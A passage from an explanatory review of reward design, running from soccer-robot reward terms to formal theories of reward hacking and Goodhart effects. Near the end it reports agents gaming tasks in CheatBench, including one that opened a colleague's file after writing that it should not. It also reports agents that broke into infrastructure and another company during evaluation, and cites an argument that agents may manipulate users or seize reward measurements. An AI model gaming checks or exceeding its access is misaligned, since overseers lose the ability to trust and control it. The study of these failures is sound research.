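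A more specific reward would not necessarily have solved either problem. The full reward already favoured a player that walked and scored over one that stood still, but the learner never found such a policy. Jeon and colleagues' running humanoid similarly got stuck with its legs turned inward. Training the OP3 separately to get up and to score gave it a better starting point.

The leaning and knee problems had a different cause. In simulation, leaning forward made the robot faster, and hard impacts did no harm because simulated gears do not break. On real robots, the lean often caused falls and the impacts damaged the knees. The penalty for knee torque and the reward for an upright posture accounted for these harms, which the simulator had left out. With these two terms, the robots rarely broke their knee gears and still scored and defended well.

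The researchers then compared the learned player with scripted movements available for the same robot:

| Skill | Scripted | Learned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 181% faster |
| Turning | 41° per second | 163° per second | 302% faster |
| Getting up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 63% less time |
| Kicking from a standing start | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 3% slower |
| Kicking after a run-up | – | 2.77 m/s | 34% faster than the scripted standing kick |

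The large gains in walking and turning were measured against a weak baseline. The scripted movements followed fixed trajectories without adjusting to what the robot sensed, although the researchers did tune the walking and turning. In an earlier study, better-optimised controllers walked at 0.45 m/s and turned at about 115° per second on a simulated OP3. The two studies are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that learning has a smaller advantage over good conventional methods. The kicking result depends entirely on the run-up, which the scripted kick did not have.

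Some of the best evidence for learning the whole game concerns defence. In ten trials where a stationary opponent had the ball, the robot always walked to a position between the ball and its own goal before approaching. When the opponent stood away from the ball, the robot went straight for the ball. No reward term encouraged the defensive position, so the penalty for conceding was apparently enough for the robot to learn it. Some RoboCup teams program the same behaviour by hand.

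The real robots were less reliable than the simulated ones, getting up and scoring within ten seconds in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation. Their joints loosened with use, and the policy was so sensitive to battery charge that they could play for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time.

### Learning to see and kick together

A robot that depends on cameras around the pitch can't play a normal match. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that uses only the robot's own camera and motion sensors. They used the Booster T1, which is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. Tsinghua University led the work, which later appeared in *Science Robotics*.

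Conventional soccer robots estimate the ball's position, then pass the estimate to separate software that controls walking. Here, object-detection software still finds the ball in the image, but the policy receives that software's noisy measurements directly and controls the head and legs together. It can therefore learn movements that help the robot see.

To train this policy in simulation, the researchers had to simulate bad eyesight. They recorded the real robot watching a ball for about an hour and fitted a model to its mistakes. In this model, the error in the ball's position has a standard deviation of

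0.149 + 0.124 × distance

in metres. For a ball 3 metres away, that is about half a metre. The simulated camera also misses the ball 10 per cent of the time even when it is in view and within 7 metres, and its measurements arrive about 116 milliseconds late.

The policy receives the last second of observations as well as the current one. Part of its network learns to estimate the ball's position from them, using the true position supplied by the simulator during training. This reduced the error just before a kick from 0.344 to 0.186 metres. The robot kicks with the arch of its foot, which is 0.23 metres long, so the remaining error is still large.

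### Seventeen rewards for one kick

The reward had 17 terms, of which these are the most informative:

| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ball gets closer to the goal | 500 | Gives feedback before the first goal |
| Robot gets closer to the ball | 50 | Brings a beginner to the ball |
| Goal | 15 | Expresses the aim |
| Each step without a fall | 3 | Encourages balance |
| Fall | −1,000 | Discourages risky movement |
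| Almost no movement for a second | −100 | Stops the robot from just standing there |
| Foot moves sideways while touching the ball | 20 | Encourages kicks with the inside of the foot |
| Foot moves forward while touching the ball | −20 | Discourages kicks with the toe |
| Movement resembles human recordings | 0.3 | Encourages natural movement |

The first two terms are potential-based and use the distances as potentials, so the robot has no reason to hover beside the ball like the player in the 1990s story. Wang and colleagues say this form guaranteed that the robot still aimed to score. But the theorem covers only these two terms and requires the potential to return to zero when an episode ends. Otherwise the robot could keep most of the reward for bringing the ball close to the goal even if its shot narrowly missed. The terms for kicking style change the best policy, as the researchers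 intended.

The reward function penalizes standing still partly to correct for another term, which rewards the robot for each step without a fall. A robot that stands still doesn't fall, so without the penalty it would be rewarded for doing nothing.

The weights in the table do not show directly how much each term counts, because the program learns two value functions. One predicts the rewards for goals and for the two distances, and the other predicts everything else. After each action, the program calculates how much better things went than each function had predicted. This difference is called the advantage. It puts the two advantages on a similar scale and combines them as

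A = 2 × A(goal) + A(other)

A large penalty for falling therefore can't mask the signal from a goal. With a single value function, the rare goals made the value estimates noisy, and the robot learned worse.

For the last term in the table, a second network learned to distinguish the robot's movements from 76 seconds of human walking and 30 seconds of human kicking. The robot received a higher reward when its movements looked more like the human ones. Without this term, it moved aggressively and switched rapidly from foot to foot as it kicked. These movements received high rewards in simulation, but Wang and colleagues judged them physically implausible. They expected that adding penalties for them would take a lot of tuning.

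The robot also came to favour one foot and wasted time walking around the ball to use it. The researchers fixed this by training the network to respond to a mirrored situation with a mirrored movement, rather than by changing the reward.

Rewards for keeping the head pointed at the ball were less necessary. The robot learned to watch the ball without them, presumably because it could not kick well otherwise. But it let the ball drift towards the edge of its view, which was riskier on the real robot, so the researchers kept the rewards.

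### From test shots to tournaments

*Dieser Fussball-Roboter kann einen menschlichen Torwart bezwingen*, a Swiss news report from watson, describes 140 trials on the real robot, ten from each of 14 ball positions. The robot scored in about 80 to 90 per cent of trials from the front of the field and 60 to 70 per cent from the back, and it never fell. One more goal would change a position's success rate by 10 percentage points, but the results were close to those of 8,192 simulated tests.

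The learned policy was also quicker than a rule-based program from the runner-up team in RoboCup's humanoid league. Starting 1.5 metres away, it kicked the ball after about 1.5 seconds whichever way it had to shoot. The rule-based program took about 2 seconds when the robot already faced the goal and about 5 when the goal was behind it, because the robot had to shuffle around the ball first. The learned policy cut the time by up to 64 per cent.

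The robot had more trouble with moving balls, scoring more than half the time only when the ball rolled at less than 0.5 metres a second, roughly a third of walking speed. It also occasionally scored against a human goalkeeper, but Wang and colleagues give no success rate, so these shots are weak evidence of how it compares with human players.

The policy has no information about teammates or opponents. It does not dribble, trap the ball or make tactical passes, and it cannot determine when to keep possession instead of shooting. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to an objective that emphasises scoring, which leads to a narrow range of movements. Keepaway had the opposite limitation because it rewarded only possession.

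The university's team, Tsinghua Hephaestus, used the policy in two tournaments in 2025, RoboCup's adult-size humanoid league and the World Humanoid Robot Games. The team won both, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11. But hand-written software assigned the players' roles, enforced the rules and controlled when the learned policy was used. Only the lead attacker could use it, and only when the ball was near and the space ahead was clear enough. The other robots used a separate walking controller.

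The 76 goals therefore can't be credited to the policy alone. The opponents also varied widely in strength. ByteDance Seed, the research group that helped develop the policy, reports a 12–0 win in the RoboCup semi-final and calls the policy a key factor in the title. The team won the five-a-side final of the Robot Games only 1–0, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua wins inaugural 5v5 soccer championship at World Humanoid Robot Games*. A fair test of the policy would compare the same team with and without it over many matches.

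### Eleven against eleven

In July 2026, RoboCup staged the first match between two full teams of eleven humanoid robots, in Incheon, South Korea. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0. The match followed the official competition and lasted only one half, on a much larger field than usual, according to DFKI, the German research centre that runs B-Human with the University of Bremen. DFKI credits the win to B-Human's passing.

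*First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026) reports that both teams used robots from Booster Robotics. Shared hardware makes a result more informative about software, because neither side can win by having a better manufacturer. But good software isn't necessarily learned, so the score does not show what reinforcement learning contributed.

Tsinghua Hephaestus also defended its title in the large-size league that year. It beat China Agricultural University's team 6–2 in the final after a 1–1 first half, according to Tsinghua University. The winners again used the Booster T1 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing-Based Team Crowned Champion at RobotCup 2026*, 2026).

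RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the eleven-a-side match a breakthrough and describes the competition as more than halfway along the path to 2050. That is true in terms of time, since 29 of the 53 years had passed. Ubbo Visser, the federation's president, said that new hardware and AI had put humanoid soccer "on another level", but he was comparing the robots with earlier robots. Neither he nor the federation estimated how far the robots were from the level of human professionals.

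In published tests, the Tsinghua policy struggles with a slowly rolling ball and doesn't perceive opponents at all, while a World Cup player controls fast passes under pressure from opponents. Shooting may be improving faster. In *RoboNaldo*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to copy a single human kick and then gradually depart from it to suit the situation. They claim to be the first to achieve an accuracy of less than a metre in general cases, though even if that holds up, it concerns only one of the skills a player needs.

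### Who writes the reward

People chose the terms in all these soccer rewards, but each team settled the details differently. Haarnoja and colleagues found their weights through an extensive search, and they suggest that future systems could instead treat some terms as limits. A limit on knee torque, for example, would stop a robot from accepting any amount of damage in return for enough goals. Liu and colleagues used match results to adjust the weights, and the Tsinghua researchers used recordings of people to avoid writing many separate rules for natural movement.

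A language model can also write the reward itself. In 2023 researchers from NVIDIA and several universities presented Eureka, which used GPT-4 for this purpose. It worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 read the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and wrote several reward functions as short programs.
2. Eureka trained a policy with each one.
3. It scored each policy on a measure of success that people had supplied.
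4. GPT-4 received the best reward function, along with a record of how its terms had changed during training, and wrote improved versions.

Policies trained with rewards written by the language model outperformed those trained with rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. In 2024 a follow-up, DrEureka, also had the language model choose how much to vary the simulator's physics. A real four-legged robot trained this way could balance and walk on a yoga ball.

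These results suggest that language models can do much of the trial and error in reward design. People still have to define success, because Eureka needs a score to choose the best reward function. For soccer, match results could provide that score, much as they did in Liu and colleagues' evolutionary process. But a search that kept whatever won simulated matches might also keep the forward lean and the knee-breaking kicks, since neither does any harm in simulation. Haarnoja and colleagues discovered these problems when real robots fell and their gears broke. People would have to include that information in the language model's instructions or in the measure of success.

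## Theories of proxy objectives drawn from the game cases

The soccer robots' broken knee gears and the circling boat each revealed something the reward had left out. For years, researchers mostly treated such cases as curiosities. From about 2016, they began to ask when a designer can safely maximise a proxy objective, and whether stronger learners make its flaws worse.

### From anecdotes to a research problem

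In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues named reward hacking as one of five practical research problems, along with harmful side effects, unsafe exploration and others. Their running example was a cleaning robot. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, the robot can get the reward by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something opaque. They listed several common causes of reward hacking, including sensors that show only part of the situation, bugs in complicated software, and Goodhart's law. This law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

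In 2018 Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems exploited flaws in their objectives. By 2020 it had about 60 entries, including the CoastRunners boat. The catalogue shows what can go wrong but not how often, because people tend to report funny or startling failures and rarely report runs in which a proxy worked well. Less striking failures are also easy to miss, such as when OpenAI Five's shaped reward hid a small improvement in play.

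### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced the anecdotes with a definition. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable. Two policies can still get the same proxy reward when they differ in ways that matter to the designer.

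Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. The table compares two proxies, one that counts the attic and the bedroom and another that counts only the attic:

| Policy | True reward | Attic and bedroom | Attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

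The attic-only proxy is hackable because switching from the second policy to the third raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. The other proxy gives those two policies the same reward, and it remains unhackable when all eight combinations of rooms are included.

Designers can also simplify a reward by ignoring differences in value. A proxy that counts the rooms equally is safe if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because it then ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone. As a rule of thumb, the details a designer leaves out should not together outweigh any single detail kept in. Andre and Teller had followed a similar rule when they scaled their soccer scores so that each component outweighed all the lesser ones combined.

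Even the safe proxy in the table fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the kitchen and bedroom every day earns a proxy reward of 1, the same as one that cleans only the attic. If it instead cleans the bedroom only nine days out of ten, it averages a true reward of 1.9 and a proxy reward of 0.9. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both measures, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

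Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is the trivial case in which either reward gives every policy the same return.

The main idea can be shown with a policy that tosses a weighted coin at the start, then follows either the best policy or the worst one throughout. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, they share a best policy and a worst one. Suppose a policy π scores the same on the true reward as a coin-tossing policy that picks the best policy 70 per cent of the time, but the same on the proxy as one that picks it 50 per cent of the time. A coin-tossing policy that picks it 60 per cent of the time then scores higher than π on the proxy and lower on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable.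 In an unhackable pair, the two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, which means both rewards rank policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues use a separate argument for policies that cannot remember a coin toss.

Potential-based shaping passes the test, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Few other proxies do.

Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite game, has a safe, nontrivial proxy that differs from the true reward. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because each of those sets still contains a continuous range of policies. Neural networks usually output probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts, so the stricter result for continuous ranges is more relevant to modern learners.

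The theorem classes almost every proxy as hackable, including many that worked. GT Sophy's reward for progress and passing did not rank all policies by finishing position, yet its cars beat four of the world's best drivers. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order, even policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is probably too strict. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety, but whether a particular proxy fails depends on which policies training reaches.

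### Why a useful proxy can turn harmful

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that the true reward rose at first during training and then fell while the proxy kept rising, in many of the cases they studied.

An invented example shows why. A cleaning robot works for up to three hours a day. An hour of cleaning adds 1 to both the proxy and the true reward. An hour of hiding dirt adds 2 to the proxy and nothing to the true reward. Training starts with an idle robot and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

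| Stage of training | Hours cleaning | Hours hiding dirt | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The day is full | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| End | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

While there is spare time, training adds two hours of hiding for every hour of cleaning, and the true reward rises. Once the day is full, the proxy reward can increase only if hiding replaces cleaning.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing happens in more complicated problems. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both rewards. When the policy reaches a face of the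 solid, it has to move along that face, and this new direction may reduce the true reward. Such a reversal is more likely with a larger angle or more training.

This picture also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy

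In the example, the angle is about 63 degrees and the proxy has a length of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, so the threshold is 2. The first stretch raises the proxy by 5 over a distance of 2.24, or 2.24 per unit, which is above the threshold. The second raises it by 1 over a distance of 1.41, or 0.71 per unit, which is below the threshold. The rule stops training when the day is full, with a true reward of 1. A robot that spent all three hours cleaning would have earned 3. Stopping early prevents the decline in true reward but doesn't find the behaviour the owner wanted.

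The researchers tested their ideas in small artificial worlds, such as grids up to 14 squares wide, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward declined late in training in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The effect can therefore occur without an unusually careless designer, but the percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often a game designer's proxy will fail. Early stopping prevented every decline but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Its guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the designer assumed.

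### More capable learners

Training for longer is only one way to put more pressure on a proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, also varied the size of the learner's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments and measured the true reward separately:

| Environment | Proxies | True reward fell | Sudden change in behaviour |
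|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the program controlled a few cars among many simulated human drivers near a motorway entrance. The true goal was short commutes, and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size instead stopped their own cars on the entrance ramp. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were on the motorway and no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp made no progress.

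Pan and colleagues call such a shift a *phase transition*. It makes testing harder, because a designer who had checked only the smaller networks would not have seen the problem. They also tested automatic detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector they report scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

In Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies. The true goal for one of the two proxies was to survive while flying smoothly, but the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but longer training raised both rewards at first and then reduced the true one. Whether this proxy counts as a failure therefore depends on whether one increases network size or training time.

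The other Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving with as few shots as possible, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. The proxy worked well, even though it seems a poor choice for a shooting game. Agents with larger networks flew more skilfully, survived much longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

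In the glucose task, the proxy was a patient's medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Many patients would call lower risk at a higher cost a success. It counts as reward hacking only from the point of view the researchers take, that of a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment.

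Pan and colleagues showed that a more capable learner can earn less true reward. Their results don't show that this is the normal outcome, since they chose all nine proxies to be flawed and four still held up as networks grew. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even when the true reward fell, so a positive correlation is not enough to make a proxy safe.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

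In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use correlation to give a less strict definition than that of Skalse and colleagues. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches the goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour, called the *base policy*. In the traffic task, this is ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

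Under ordinary driving, higher average speeds do go with shorter commutes. The correlation broke down when the cars stopped on the ramp, because human drivers almost never stop there indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. If r is the correlation and both gains are measured against the base policy, in standard deviations, they prove that

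gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Chi-squared (χ²) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It grows quickly as rare events become common. If stopping on the ramp takes up 1 per cent of the time under the base policy and 10 per cent under the new one, χ² is about 0.8. If it takes up 50 per cent under the new policy, χ² is about 24.

Suppose r is 0.8. A policy that gains 0.9 on the proxy with a χ² of 1 must gain at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.375, in true reward. Another policy gains 1.1 on the proxy but has moved further, with a χ² of 4. The lower bound on its true gain is (1.1 − 1.2) / 0.8, or −0.125, so its true reward may have fallen.

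Companies that train language models on human judgements already use a penalty of this kind, but it usually applies to the probabilities of individual actions. Small changes in those can add up. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step remained close to the base policy by that measure, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalised differences in the situations and actions that occur over time. The table gives the true reward in four of their five tests, where higher is better:

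| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty | New penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every row, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the new penalty improved the results. The fifth test used a language model, for which the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, and χ² did slightly better there than the usual formula.

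In the test behind the glucose row, Laidlaw and colleagues made the patient's health the true reward and had the proxy emphasise the cost of insulin, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' arrangement.

The results also make the method look somewhat better than it might in practice, because the table uses the best penalty strength for each approach, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to estimate. The pandemic policy avoided reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Their method works best when a decent policy already exists. AlphaZero began with random play, and a strong penalty for leaving that behaviour would have kept it from learning much.

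### The right reward and the wrong goal

The theorems about proxies do not cover an agent that learns the wrong goal from the right reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, as the designers wanted. In the training levels, however, the coin was always at the far right end.

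When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same rewards in training, just as "go to the ball" and "go north" had for the robot dog.

In CoinRun, the proxy and the true reward were identical, so comparing them would not have revealed that the agent could miss the coin. The natural fix was to vary the training levels rather than change the reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of those levels, the agent missed it much less often. In CoastRunners, by contrast, more varied courses would still have rewarded circling wherever the targets allowed it.

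### The dispute over reward itself

Researchers who study proxies assume that a true reward exists, even if nobody can write it down. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues asked when that assumption is justified. Under Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. They proved that this is true exactly when a person's preferences satisfy five conditions, four of which are standard in the theory of rational choice. The fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one time step to the next.

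Preferences can easily violate continuity, one of the standard conditions. Suppose a team prefers scoring to not scoring and prefers not scoring to injuring a spectator. Continuity requires that the team accept some sufficiently small chance of injury in exchange for a goal. A team that accepts no such chance has a coherent objective, but no ordinary reward can express it exactly. In practice, a very large penalty for injuries may come close enough. The alternative is a fixed limit, like the one Haarnoja and colleagues suggested for knee torque.

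David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), arguing that maximising a reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. On this view, nobody needs to design a separate objective for each ability. A squirrel that maximises its food, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels.

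Games provide some of the best evidence for the view that reward produces ability. Simulated soccer players learned to spread out, and hiders in hide-and-seek learned to build shelters, without a specific reward for either. But the soccer players also needed human recordings and drills, so their match reward was not enough on its own. Even if reward does produce ability, that ability may not serve the designers' purpose. The boat in CoastRunners became very good at scoring points by hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it didn't finish the race.

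In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton proposed a way to make rewards serve people better. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements according to what the user wants, and adjust the reward when the user is dissatisfied. Their best argument is that the reward does not have to be perfect at the start, because people would show concern if an agent began to pursue a goal too far, and the reward would change.

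Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agreed that such agents could become very capable but argued that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make them care about people. A reward based on a user's reactions gives a sufficiently capable agent a reason to deceive or manipulate the user, or to take control of the measurements. People can correct the agent only if they notice the problem and can still change the reward, and the agent may gain by preventing both.

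The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can correct a reward faster than an agent learns to influence them. Experiments with games partly support Silver and Sutton's view. When Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons during training, their agents avoided failures that appeared when the comparisons stopped early. But an Atari agent could affect its human judges only through the clips they watched. It could not contact them or alter their records, so these experiments hardly test Byrnes's objection.

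### From gridworlds to language-model agents

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a version of the cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues had imagined ten years earlier. The robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can cover dirt with a rug or carry it to the bin. The proxy counts the squares that do not look dirty, up to 24, and the true reward counts the patches that reach the bin.

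After 500 episodes, a small deep Q-network trained on the proxy scored 23 on it but earned a true reward of 0. Osei then trained another agent with a penalty for covering dirt or still carrying it when an episode ended. This agent also scored 23 on the proxy, but it delivered two of the four patches and covered none. In this grid, the total proxy gain always equals the true reward plus the number of penalised events, so the penalty exactly measures the gap between the proxy gain and the true reward.

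The experiment demonstrates the problem clearly but tests the fix less well. The penalised agent also trained for 300 more episodes and learned from recorded examples of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The penalty also did not stop every kind of gaming, since the agent finished the episode still carrying a piece of dirt. Osei could write an exact penalty because the grid offered only two ways to cheat, both known in advance. The results also come from a single layout.

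Language-model agents have far more ways to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten categories of task, including mathematics, programming and board games. In most tasks, the instructions made clear that the agent should do its own work, while a planted clue led to a forbidden shortcut. In the board-game tasks, for example, an agent played chess or Go from a favourable position, and a configuration file revealed how to reach a game engine. Finding the clue did not count as cheating, but calling the engine did.

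The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each agent cheated at mathematics and board games. The overall score averages all ten categories, including a separate measure of how far an agent's estimates shift towards a user's opinions.

| Agent | Mathematics | Board games | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82 | 50 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 2 | 46 |
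| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 25 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 34 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 82 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 0 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 93 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 78 |

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because in several tasks honest work could not succeed. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejected the correct count and accepted only a planted number, and the writing task failed any text that did not closely match another candidate's. The tests therefore show what agents do when honest work keeps failing and a shortcut is available. They don't show how the agents learned to take shortcuts, because Phan and colleagues did not train them.

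Misunderstanding explains some of the cheating. In a separate chess test, agents played against a strong engine and could secretly consult a second one. The original instructions described the test as a measure of their ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent could do unaided. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to playing "with other players", the share of games in which GPT-6 Astra used the second engine fell from 90 to 15 per cent, and the share for Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 30 per cent to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop for Astra is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

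Misunderstanding can't explain all of the cheating. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its ability. After the checker had rejected seven designs, the agent found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at the file, and opened it in its next action. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions reduced Astra's overall score from 47 to 3 per cent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75 to 59 per cent.

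In a more serious case, OpenAI agents being evaluated with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's August 2026 account, cited by Phan and colleagues, lists reward gaming as a contributing factor.

*CheatBench* gives only partial support to the idea that more capable agents cheat more. On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than newer models and were less likely to use the ones they found. But Claude Opus 5 had an average cheating rate of 49 per cent over the nine categories other than the one on users' opinions, while its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11 per cent.
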